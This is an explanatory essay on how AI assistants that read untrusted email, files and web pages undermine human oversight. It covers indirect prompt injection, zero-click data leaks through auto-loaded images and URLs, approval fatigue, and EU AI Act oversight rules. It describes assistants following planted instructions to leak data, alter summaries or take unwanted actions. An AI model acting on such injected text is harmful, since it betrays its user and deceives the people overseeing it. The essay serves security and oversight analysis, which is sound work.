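# How automatic reading of untrusted email, documents and web pages weakens human oversight of AI assistants

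## What does it mean for an assistant to read things its user never chose?

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to work with a person's own data. It can read the user's email, files and calendar and search the web, and many assistants can also send messages, save files or fill in forms. Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini all do some of this. To be useful, an assistant has to read a lot, much of which its user never chose. Automatic reading includes reading an item because a search returned it, because a scheduled task ran, or because an incoming message triggered the assistant.

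An assistant that reads a mailbox automatically takes in text written mostly by other people, and a language model can mistake a sentence in an email for an order from its user. Many plans for keeping people in control of AI systems rely on someone choosing, approving or checking at some stage. That person will find it hard to do this well without knowing what the assistant has read.

In an ordinary case, an employee asks her company's assistant on Friday afternoon for a summary of the week. Her inbox holds an unopened email from a stranger, which arrived on Tuesday. She does not mention it in her request, and she has no reason to think of it.

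### How an unread email reaches the model

Apart from what it learned in training, a language model has only the text that the product gives it, called the context. The context usually holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched. The model receives all of this as one stream, "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (the word fragments a model processes), as the programmer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

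Microsoft describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot handles a request in the product's application card, a public account of how the system works. The user types a request in an app such as Word or Outlook. Before sending it to the model, Copilot adds text from files the user supplied or from "other content discovered by Microsoft 365 Copilot". Copilot then checks the model's answer, sometimes fetching more material, and returns it to the app, where the user can review it. Microsoft calls supplying the model with such sources "grounding". Grounding is useful because an answer that draws on an organization's actual documents is likely to be more accurate than one that draws on the model's memory. But most of the context is added after the user writes the short request and before they read the finished answer.

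Retrieval decides which items enter the context. The product can't put a whole mailbox into the context for every question, so it searches an index it has built beforehand. Microsoft's documentation on semantic indexing describes several methods working together, including keyword matching. Another method converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search can then find items close in meaning to the request even when they share no words with it. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also looks for words like "elated" and "amazed", which the user never typed. The ranking also uses personal signals, such as whom the user works with.

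The index covers the user's own mailbox. Microsoft turns the index on automatically and customers cannot turn it off, though administrators can exclude particular SharePoint sites (shared document stores) from the company-wide part.

In such a search, the personal signals ought to count against the stranger's email, since the employee has never dealt with the sender, but it is hard to judge from outside how much weight they carry. Similarity of meaning gives less protection, because the sender decides what the email is about. A request as broad as "summarize my week" increases the risk, because nearly anything that arrived since Monday could reasonably be included.

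Access permissions do not settle the question either. Copilot reads only what its user already has the right to read. Microsoft reasonably emphasizes this rule, since it stops one employee from seeing another's files. But the rule does not restrict who wrote an item, so Copilot can still read an email that a stranger sent to the employee.

### Selected, retrieved and triggered reading

Assistants come to read an item in three different ways, which leave the user with very different amounts of control.

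In selected reading, the user chooses the item the assistant reads. Outlook, Microsoft's email program, has a Summarize button at the top of each message thread, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* (February 2026). If the employee opens the stranger's email and presses that button, she knows what the assistant is about to read and roughly where it came from. Her control is still incomplete, because she may not have looked at every message in the thread. The screen also may not show everything in a file. For example, a web page can contain text that the browser doesn't display but the model receives. She can still decide not to press the button.

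In retrieved reading, the user asks for something and a search supplies the items the assistant reads. The Friday summary is a typical case. Microsoft's advice on starting the day with Copilot in Outlook suggests the prompt "Summarize the most important emails I received since yesterday afternoon." Users make such a request because they have not read the emails and want the assistant to work out which ones matter. ChatGPT works similarly for people who connect their Google accounts. OpenAI explains that it can then draw on Gmail, Calendar and Drive for "information needed for the supported requests you make", and ChatGPT works out which information that is.

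Triggered reading does without the request. A clock or an incoming message starts the assistant, and the user may be asleep. Several current products do this, with varying degrees of independence:

- Copilot in Outlook has a feature, Prioritize my inbox, that reviews emails as they arrive. Microsoft describes it as giving each one a high, normal or low priority, along with a reason why the message might matter.
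- Gemini prepares a daily brief from Gmail, Calendar and earlier chats. Google offers it to paying adult users in the United States who have connected those apps and turned on Gemini's memory. For them it is on unless they turn it off.
- ChatGPT runs tasks on a schedule, as often as hourly on paid plans, and can also start one when a new Gmail message comes in. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user can narrow the trigger to a certain sender or subject.
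- Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents (assistants that carry out tasks with some independence), lets a company start an agent on an event such as a new file or the passing of a set time. A beginners' workshop, Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, teaches people to set one off whenever an email reaches a monitored inbox.

In most of these cases someone did make a choice, but only once and in advance. A ChatGPT user who sets up an email-triggered task reviews its trigger, conditions and instructions. The task may then run up to 30 times an hour on messages that did not exist when the user approved it. OpenAI says a task may pause for approval before it sends a message or changes outside data, but by then the assistant has already read the email, under a permission the user gave when connecting the account.

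In Copilot Studio, it can be hard to say who an agent's user is. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an agent with an event trigger runs on the credentials of the person who built it. To run unattended, it must also use those credentials for every action that requires a login. So an agent set up months ago by a colleague in another department may use that colleague's access rights to open an email sent to a shared sales inbox. Anyone who thinks to check can review a step-by-step record of the agent's actions afterwards.

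Retrieved and triggered reading also combine. One worked example in OpenAI's developer documentation is a scheduled task that prepares briefs for upcoming meetings from calendar entries and "related emails". The task runs on a schedule, and a search selects what the assistant reads. If the employee had set up her weekly summary as a recurring task, the stranger's email could have entered the context without anyone making a request that Friday.

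The term "zero-click" tends to mislead here. Security researchers use it for an attack that doesn't require the victim to open, click or approve the hostile item. The best-known cases in assistants mostly involve retrieved reading, but the term suggests triggered reading, with the victim away from the desk. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) applies it to three flaws that the security firm Cato Networks found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) had applied it to an earlier flaw in the same product. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes how the email stays in the inbox until the user makes a legitimate request that causes Copilot to retrieve it. The victim has done nothing to the email, but she is at the keyboard and about to read an answer. By suggesting that she is absent, the term tends to hide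 the question of whether her presence works as a safeguard.

### Untrusted input and indirect prompt injection

This matters mainly because not everything in the mailbox comes from the employee herself. Untrusted input is any text or file that someone other than the user or the operator could have written, such as the stranger's email, web pages, calendar invitations from outside and documents that a supplier has shared. Nearly all of it is harmless, and an assistant that refused to read any of it would be of little use in an office.

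Some specialists use a narrower definition. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, a study with several co-authors from Microsoft's security response team, let each system's policy determine which sources it trusts. In one example, an assistant summarizing an inbox treats mail from outside the organization as untrusted and mail from colleagues as trusted. That is a sensible way to describe how a particular defense behaves. They also caution that content labeled as trusted can still be malicious, since an attacker may be an insider or may have got into a trusted resource. For questions about oversight, the broader definition seems better. The employee hasn't reviewed her colleague's unread email any more than the stranger's, and if an attacker has taken over the colleague's account, the policy will label the attacker's email as trusted.

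Untrusted input makes indirect prompt injection possible. An attacker places instructions in an email, document or web page, and a model that reads them follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker takes no part in the conversation. The idea goes back to February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) showed that an attacker could remotely steer other people's assistants by planting instructions in data the model was likely to retrieve. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages accordingly.

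Willison coined the broader term, prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs as a command something that it should have stored as data. He complains that many people now confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. The confusion matters because a developer may dismiss a jailbreak as an embarrassment for the model's maker, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim.

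Chang and colleagues argue that it is impossible in general to recognize an injected instruction by its wording, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a proper command in another. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the summary should cover that line, but if the user asked the assistant to do what the document says, the line is a legitimate instruction. The sender's identity matters too, since a request for confidential figures may be routine from a colleague and an attack from an outsider. Recognizing an injection therefore requires knowing what the user wanted and where the text came from. A person who had picked the item would often know both. In the Friday case, the employee knows what she wanted but doesn't know that the email exists.

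### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction can do only as much damage as the assistant's other abilities allow. The combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out is usually called the lethal trifecta, a name Willison gave it in June 2025. An attacker can make an assistant with all three fetch private data and send it to them, which is known as exfiltration.

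Removing any one of the three elements prevents the theft. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give the assistant instructions. If there is no route out, an injected instruction may still lead the assistant to collect confidential material, but the assistant can't send it to anyone.

An email assistant is a difficult case because the mailbox supplies two of the elements at once. It is full of private correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. The remaining element is a way to send data out, and Willison lists many. Any tool that can make a web request will do, whether it calls another service, loads an image or offers the user a link. The employee has to click on a link, and might hesitate, whereas the app can load an image without any action from her.

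Willison reports that vendors usually respond to a disclosed attack by blocking the route it used to send data out. This fix is reasonable and often quick, but it does nothing to stop the model from reading the hostile text or following it. He is also pessimistic about protecting users who combine tools from several suppliers, since no single vendor then controls all three elements, and he advises these users to avoid the combination altogether. That advice is hard to follow for someone who wants help with email, because an assistant can't summarize her week if it can't see her private mail or can see only the messages she wrote herself.

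The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an assistant can pass it and still do harm. The consequences of prompt injection that Chang and colleagues list include unwanted actions, account takeover, and instructions that stay in an assistant's memory and affect later sessions. Greshake and colleagues drew attention to a more modest harm that doesn't require data to leave. The injected text can change what the assistant tells its own user, so that a summary of someone's email leaves things out or gets them wrong. Suppose the company has closed every route by which data could leave. The stranger's email may still alter the Friday summary, for example by changing a deadline or dropping a supplier's complaint. The employee asked for the summary so that she would not have to read the messages, and she is unlikely to check it against one she has never opened.

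## What is promised when an assistant is said to be under human oversight?

The employee who doesn't check her Friday summary may assume that some safeguard would catch a serious error. Vendors do promise safeguards, often calling them human oversight, but the phrase covers quite different arrangements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. This definition includes both an employee who presses Send on a draft and an administrator who could switch the assistant off but has never seen the draft.

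Vendors' documents contain five promises:

1. The user decides what the assistant does.
2. The assistant asks before it takes a consequential action.
3. A person reviews the assistant's output before that output has any effect.
4. An automated check watches when the person does not.
5. Administrators can limit the assistant, log what it does and stop it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork is a useful example because Microsoft describes its controls at length. Users describe the result they want in ordinary language, and Cowork, an agent, carries out the many steps needed, such as sending email, scheduling meetings and editing files.

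### Deciding and approving

OpenAI told users "you're always in control" in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, its 2025 launch post for an assistant that browses and acts through its own virtual computer. It explained that they could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task. Microsoft is more careful in its *Application card* for Cowork, where it writes that Cowork "doesn't take autonomous action without user direction or approval".

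A user's direction can be very general. Cowork breaks a request into steps by itself, and a user can schedule a prompt, such as an inbox summary, to run regularly. The user directs such a task without choosing which emails Cowork reads.

Promises that an assistant will ask before acting vary in scope. Microsoft's overview of the Cowork preview first says that users approve "each action before it happens", but later says that Cowork asks only about "important" or "sensitive" actions. OpenAI's launch post likewise limits approval requests to "actions of consequence". The narrower promise makes for a better product, since an employee who had to approve every search would get little help. But Microsoft's list of sensitive actions covers sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files, and does not include reading. A stranger's email may therefore have already influenced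 an action by the time Cowork asks the employee to approve it.

Users can also select a "Don't ask again" option next to the Send button, which Microsoft describes as skipping the request for similar actions in the current conversation. The choice lapses when the conversation ends, which limits the damage from a careless click. But the option is hard to reconcile with the claim in Microsoft's card that the approval system "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". A user who selects it on her first email has consented to a type of action, but not in any ordinary sense to the fifth email, because that email did not exist when she clicked.

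A Microsoft (2026) roadmap entry for Copilot Studio, dated 1 September and marked as in development, describes a switch that lets the person building an agent require human approval whenever the agent tries to use a particular tool. The pause for approval does not depend on the agent's instructions, so hostile text can't use prompt injection to make the agent skip it. The switch protects only the tools for which the builder has turned it on.

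### Reviewing, monitoring and administering

Microsoft advises Cowork's users to treat generated documents and messages as drafts and to review them before approving any send or share action. Microsoft is promising that Cowork will show the user an email before sending it, and instructing the user to read it. In the preview overview, Microsoft also describes looking over the results as the last step of a typical task and suggests that users "check sent messages", which can reveal a mistake only after the recipient has the message.

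This promise is harder to apply to a summary than to an outgoing email. A summary takes effect when the employee reads and believes it, so nobody has a chance to review it before then.

Automated checks are supposed to catch what people miss. Process Excellence Network's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent that performs complex, multistep tasks* reports that OpenAI trained the agent to resist prompt injections and uses monitoring to detect and respond to attacks. OpenAI presented user confirmation as a further layer of protection. It also advised users to disconnect data sources that a task doesn't need, which suggests it did not expect these protections to stop every attack.

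Microsoft's account of Cowork's classifiers (models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) is less reassuring on this danger. Microsoft says they look for harmful content in users' prompts and in generated responses, in categories that include hate speech, violence and self-harm. An instruction to forward a contract fits none of these categories, and it would arrive in an email, which is neither a prompt nor a response. Microsoft did separately test whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into unauthorized actions, such as emailing the wrong people, but it describes what good and bad results would look like without giving a success rate.

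Administrators are the remaining layer of oversight. According to Microsoft's adoption site, they control who can use Cowork, but an administrator may have that control without having made a decision. *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, Microsoft's notice about the preview release, told administrators that the product was on by default for eligible organizations and that they did not need to do anything. Logging has a similar weakness. Copilot Studio's step-by-step record of an agent's actions is valuable to an investigator, but it can't prevent a leak that nobody is looking for.

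### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed official version of these promises is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or identify them for the organization using it (the deployer) to put in place.

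Article 14 then sets out what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

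This last requirement is modest, because a person can know about automation bias and still be influenced by it. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place among the more technical ones, since automation bias is only one of many psychological influences on an overseer. Others include exhaustion and lack of motivation.

They also point out that this list of abilities leaves out the system's input. That is a serious omission for an assistant that reads strangers' email. The employee might interpret her summary correctly and still not know whose words influenced it. A regulator could perhaps argue that watching for anomalies includes watching the input, but the article doesn't make this explicit.

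Most of Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that anyone check a particular result. Lawmakers made an exception for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, because they thought the stakes justified a human check. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

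None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the systems they cover, but days before that date an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

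Even then, an ordinary office assistant will probably not be covered. It is unlikely to count as a safety component, since the European Union's amending law excludes systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. It could still be covered under the Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring and education as examples. Summarizing a week's email is not on the list, but the assistant's status would change if the employee's company also used it to screen job applicants.

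The boundary is less certain for general-purpose products. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages those uses. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft extends this reasoning to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Microsoft tells Cowork's users to avoid uses that could affect someone's access to credit, education or employment, among other things. Whether that would satisfy a regulator depends on how Microsoft presents the product elsewhere. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

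An AI system's risk classification under the EU AI Act depends on what the provider intends the system to do, not on whether it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant that could leak a whole company's correspondence can therefore fall outside Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Approval steps under strain

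Without a legal duty, much depends on the approval request, which Microsoft calls Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) discusses such requests. It came out of a May 2026 meeting and has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. A companion report on managing the risks of agents treats human oversight as one of ten principles.

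They find that the major platforms have independently arrived at similar designs. Operator, a browsing agent from OpenAI, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to the user, who can then change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. In each case the agent pauses, shows the proposed action and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision.

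Operator also had a "watch mode", which required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. This safeguard depended on where the agent was working, not only on what it was about to do. It made the user more likely to be watching when the agent read hostile text, but the user would still have to recognize the text as hostile.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that oversight of individual actions is "already showing strain". Much of their evidence comes from AI companies. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue, in which users get used to requests and start approving them without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the problem by wearing reviewers down or showing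 them a harmless-looking summary. These are informed judgments and forecasts. Vendors have commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions, but companies that promote approval requests as a safeguard have little to gain from exaggerating how badly they work.

In Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. That seems right for people who are watching an agent work, but it is less reassuring for scheduled tasks, which may run with nobody watching.

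They favor graduated autonomy, which means asking for human decisions at points chosen according to risk and reversibility, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This would spare users many pointless requests. But an agent can handle ordinary email reliably for months without meeting a hostile message, so its record may be little evidence of how it would respond to one.

The companion report also sets a demanding standard for stopping an agent. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. An office assistant can easily meet part of this standard, for example by moving a file back to its old folder, but no control can retrieve a confidential email from an attacker's mailbox.

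### Testing one approval request

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a person's oversight is effective. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that it works if and only if the overseer meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognize the risk and choose a suitable response.
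- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Suppose the employee asks Cowork to summarize her week and email the summary to her manager. An instruction in the stranger's email causes the model to give the wrong deadline for a supplier's contract. Cowork then asks her to approve the email to her manager. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes a dialog that shows the email's full text, with buttons to send or cancel.

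She has causal power, because she can press Cancel to keep the false deadline from reaching her manager. If she had chosen "Don't ask again" earlier in the conversation, she would have lost that chance. Either way, the assistant has already read the text, and she can't undo that.

The request fails on epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the purpose, but the dialog doesn't provide it. It shows her the full text of the message, including the deadline, but not that a stranger's email changed the deadline. Unless she remembers the correct date, she has no reason to doubt the one shown. She would be much more likely to notice the change if the hostile instruction had added an unfamiliar recipient and the preview showed the address. The same dialog can therefore be adequate against one attack and nearly useless against another.

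The employee may have self-control on some days and not on others. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander, and they count such oversight as ineffective. The employee is in a similar position when she faces her fifteenth harmless request of the afternoon, and she is also trying to do her own job.

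Her intentions are mostly good, but her wish not to mislead her manager conflicts with her wish to get the summary sent. Sterz and colleagues warn of this kind of role conflict when the person overseeing a system also relies on it for their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend separating the roles, so that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval. A bank could do that for large payments, but with a personal email assistant it would mean having a colleague read the employee's mail, which few people would accept. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the design of oversight jobs and suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions. That may help people whose job is oversight, but the employee was hired for other work.

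All four conditions are necessary, so her approval is not effective oversight against this attack. The test rests on argument, not experiment, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and set no threshold for how much is enough. It is still more useful than asking whether a human was in the loop, because it identifies what that human lacked.

### Responsibility after approval

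The company could lose a contract because of the false deadline. On its support page for the preview of Cowork on personal accounts, Microsoft tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." Microsoft does not distinguish there between actions the user approved and actions she never saw. In the same notice, it warns that malicious hidden instructions may deceive Copilot and asks users to monitor the results closely.

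Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility leads to a different answer. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. The employee could have canceled the email, but she didn't know anything that would have given her a reason to. They also allow several parties to share responsibility, so the company that deployed the assistant could be responsible if it met the same conditions. They caution against reading this as a legal test, and a court might well decide differently.

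In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a task that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The Cancel button gave the employee a choice, but the dialog did not give her the information she needed to use it well. She may therefore blame herself for a mistake she had little chance of spotting.

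Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that it now falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the tools needed to do it well. In its notice, for example, Microsoft makes users responsible for the effects of instructions that it describes as hidden.

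## At which point does the person drop out?

The employee can't respond to an instruction she hasn't seen, so it matters a lot when she loses the chance to see it. If she had handled the stranger's email herself, she would have had several chances to stop it from doing harm. When an assistant handles it, most of those chances have passed before she sees Friday's summary.

### Arrival and retrieval

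When an email arrives in an ordinary email program, a person sees an unfamiliar sender and a subject line and decides whether to open the message. If she opens it, she can still leave the links and attachments alone. She may also have to decide whether to load the pictures. Classic Outlook blocks pictures from the internet until the user allows them, according to Microsoft's *Block or unblock automatic picture downloads in classic Outlook email messages*. Outlook for Mac also blocks them, partly for privacy. Microsoft's *Automatically download pictures from the Internet in Outlook for Mac* explains that downloading a picture can alert the sender that the address is active and that the message arrived.

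People sometimes make bad decisions about email, which is why phishing works. But they can see the message they are deciding about, and it normally has no effect unless they act on it.

Once an assistant does the reading, ignoring the email no longer protects her. The unopened message is already in the index, and Friday's search may return it without her ever opening it. She still controls the wording of her request. If she asked only about messages from her manager, the stranger's email would probably stay out of the context, but she wanted to know about her whole week. If a task runs whenever new mail arrives, she lacks even that control, because the stranger starts the task by sending the email.

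### Why the model can mistake an email for an order

The model then reads the email. If the employee had opened it and found a request to forward a contract, she might have fallen for it, but she would have known that it came from a stranger. A language model can treat such a request roughly as if the employee had written it herself.

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to wrongly expect a similar fix.

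SQL injection works on websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. Parameterized queries prevent it. The developer writes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value, so the database engine never treats that text as part of the command.

A language model has no separate place for values. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it. That text includes both the employee's request and the stranger's email. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, train the model to prioritize its user's instructions, or scan for suspicious text. David C thinks these techniques are worth having because they make attacks harder. But they all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, and he warns customers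 to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterized queries fix SQL injection. This is an expert's judgment rather than a proof, and models could become much harder to fool even if he is right. He does show that a developer can't currently get the same kind of guarantee from a model as from a database.

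David C instead compares the assistant to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The employee's assistant fits this description because it can read her mail and perhaps send messages in her name, while the stranger can do neither. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is behind each request. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because he doesn't think a similar repair is possible. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the assistant has, and to restrict the tools accordingly.

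The employee could easily clear up the confusion, since she knows what she asked for and that she didn't write the email. But the assistant doesn't consult her at this step.

### Why no request appears before reading

The assistant could, in principle, ask the user before it reads anything. Involving her makes sense because, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, only she knows what she wants, and another model can at best infer it. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent was running. None let users label which sources of text to trust.

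Approval rules mostly cover changes. Cowork's list of sensitive actions leaves out reading, and the same division appears in very different products:

- ChatGPT has a setting called "Allow read actions" for connected apps such as Gmail. With this setting, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, it reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- Custom agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot can use plugins, which connect them to other services. Microsoft says that Copilot asks the user the first time it uses a plugin. After that, operations that retrieve data need no confirmation by default, while other operations show the user what data Copilot is about to send.
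- Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and searches project files without approval. In its manual mode, it asks before editing files or running most commands, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sets out.
- *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which read-only actions "flow freely".

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends approving reading and searching automatically. It puts sending an email in a middle category, where the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and lets them undo the action. This is more permissive than Cowork and seems a mistake, because a user can rarely take back an email once the recipient has it.

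The exemption for reading is easier to defend. Reading a message doesn't delete or alter anything, and asking permission to read each message would defeat the purpose of a summary.

Asking more often might not help her much. ChatGPT also has an "Always ask" setting, which covers reading. When it asks, it may show a card describing the app and the proposed action. If that action is a search of her mailbox for the past week, she would have good reason to allow it, since she has just asked for a summary of that week. She also can't know that the search will return the stranger's email, because ChatGPT hasn't run it yet.

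The exemption is based on what the assistant might do to the user's data, so it overlooks the risk that text in the data could influence the assistant. Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, and an assistant that trusts the label may skip the confirmation. The protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) point out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the assistant has in the same session. The standard has a separate label for tools that deal with the outside world, whose results may contain untrusted text, but a label can't make the model ignore what it reads. One of several remedies under discussion is for the assistant to become stricter about approvals after reading untrusted text.

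### When showing the answer sends the data

Suppose the stranger's email contains an instruction for the model to pass on information from another message. If the assistant tries to send that information by email, a well-designed product will require the employee's approval first. But data can also leave through actions that the product treats as reading.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one such route. When an app fetches a web page or image, it sends the full web address to the host site, and sites commonly log these addresses. A manipulated model can produce an address that contains private information. If the app then loads the image or previews the link, the site's owner receives that information. OpenAI notes that this may happen in the background without the user noticing, even if nothing sensitive appears in the chat.

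In such a case, the data leaves when the app loads part of an answer to display it. This loading doesn't trigger an approval request. The employee hasn't clicked on anything, and the assistant hasn't used a tool for sending messages.

Outlook waits for permission before loading pictures because loading one could tell a sender that the message arrived. An assistant's app that loads pictures without asking could reveal the contents of the rest of the mailbox to that sender. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described by Reddy and Gujral, used automatically loaded images. Embrace The Red had already reported a leak that required no click to both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, according to its *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

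OpenAI now has ChatGPT check a web address before loading it automatically. If an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address, the address is unlikely to hold one user's secrets. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. When warned, the user makes a decision that the app used to make silently. The warning covers only data that could leak through the address, and OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

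### What remains afterwards

If the employee had handled the email herself, she would probably remember opening it, and any reply would be in her Sent folder. When an assistant reads it for her, the email may still look unopened, and the evidence of what happened is in a log. For companies on its enterprise plan, OpenAI records every call that ChatGPT makes to a connected app. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's input and output. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls could give early warning.

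That advice is useful to a security team but does little for the employee, who would need a reason to suspect something, access to the log and time to read it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that most agent products let users see a history of the agent's actions, but that the history is so long and complex that it is very hard to inspect in practice.

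### How much approval can stop

A simple formula shows how much protection to expect from approval requests. Count as a harmful attempt any case in which the model has followed an injected instruction and is about to do something the user wouldn't want. Let *f* be the share of these attempts that trigger an approval request, and *b* the share of those requests that the person refuses. Then:

share of harmful attempts stopped by approval = *f* × *b*

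The person's miss rate is 1 − *b*. A harmful attempt gets past approval if no request appears, which happens in a share 1 − *f* of cases, or if the person allows the request, which happens in a share *f* × (1 − *b*). These shares add up to 1 − *f* × *b*.

The values in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates for any product.

| Invented case | *f* | *b* | Stopped, out of 100 attempts |
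|---|---|---|---|
| Most attempts trigger a request; careful person | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Most attempts trigger a request; distracted person | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Few attempts trigger a request; careful person | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Few attempts trigger a request; distracted person | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No attempt triggers a request; careful person | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No attempt triggers a request; perfect person | 0 | 1 | 0 |

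Suppose a company trains its distracted staff until they are careful. If *f* is 0.8, they stop 32 more attempts in every hundred. If *f* is 0.2, they stop 8 more. If *f* is zero, the training makes no difference, because the staff never receive a request to review. Approval can never stop a larger share of attempts than *f*, however careful the staff are.

When an automatically loaded image leaks data, *f* is zero unless the product checks the address first. It is also zero when the Friday summary contains a false deadline, because the assistant doesn't ask permission to give an answer. If Cowork then asks her to approve emailing that summary to her manager, *f* rises to one, but *b* stays low because the request doesn't show that the deadline was changed. A low *b* can therefore result from missing information as well as from inattention.

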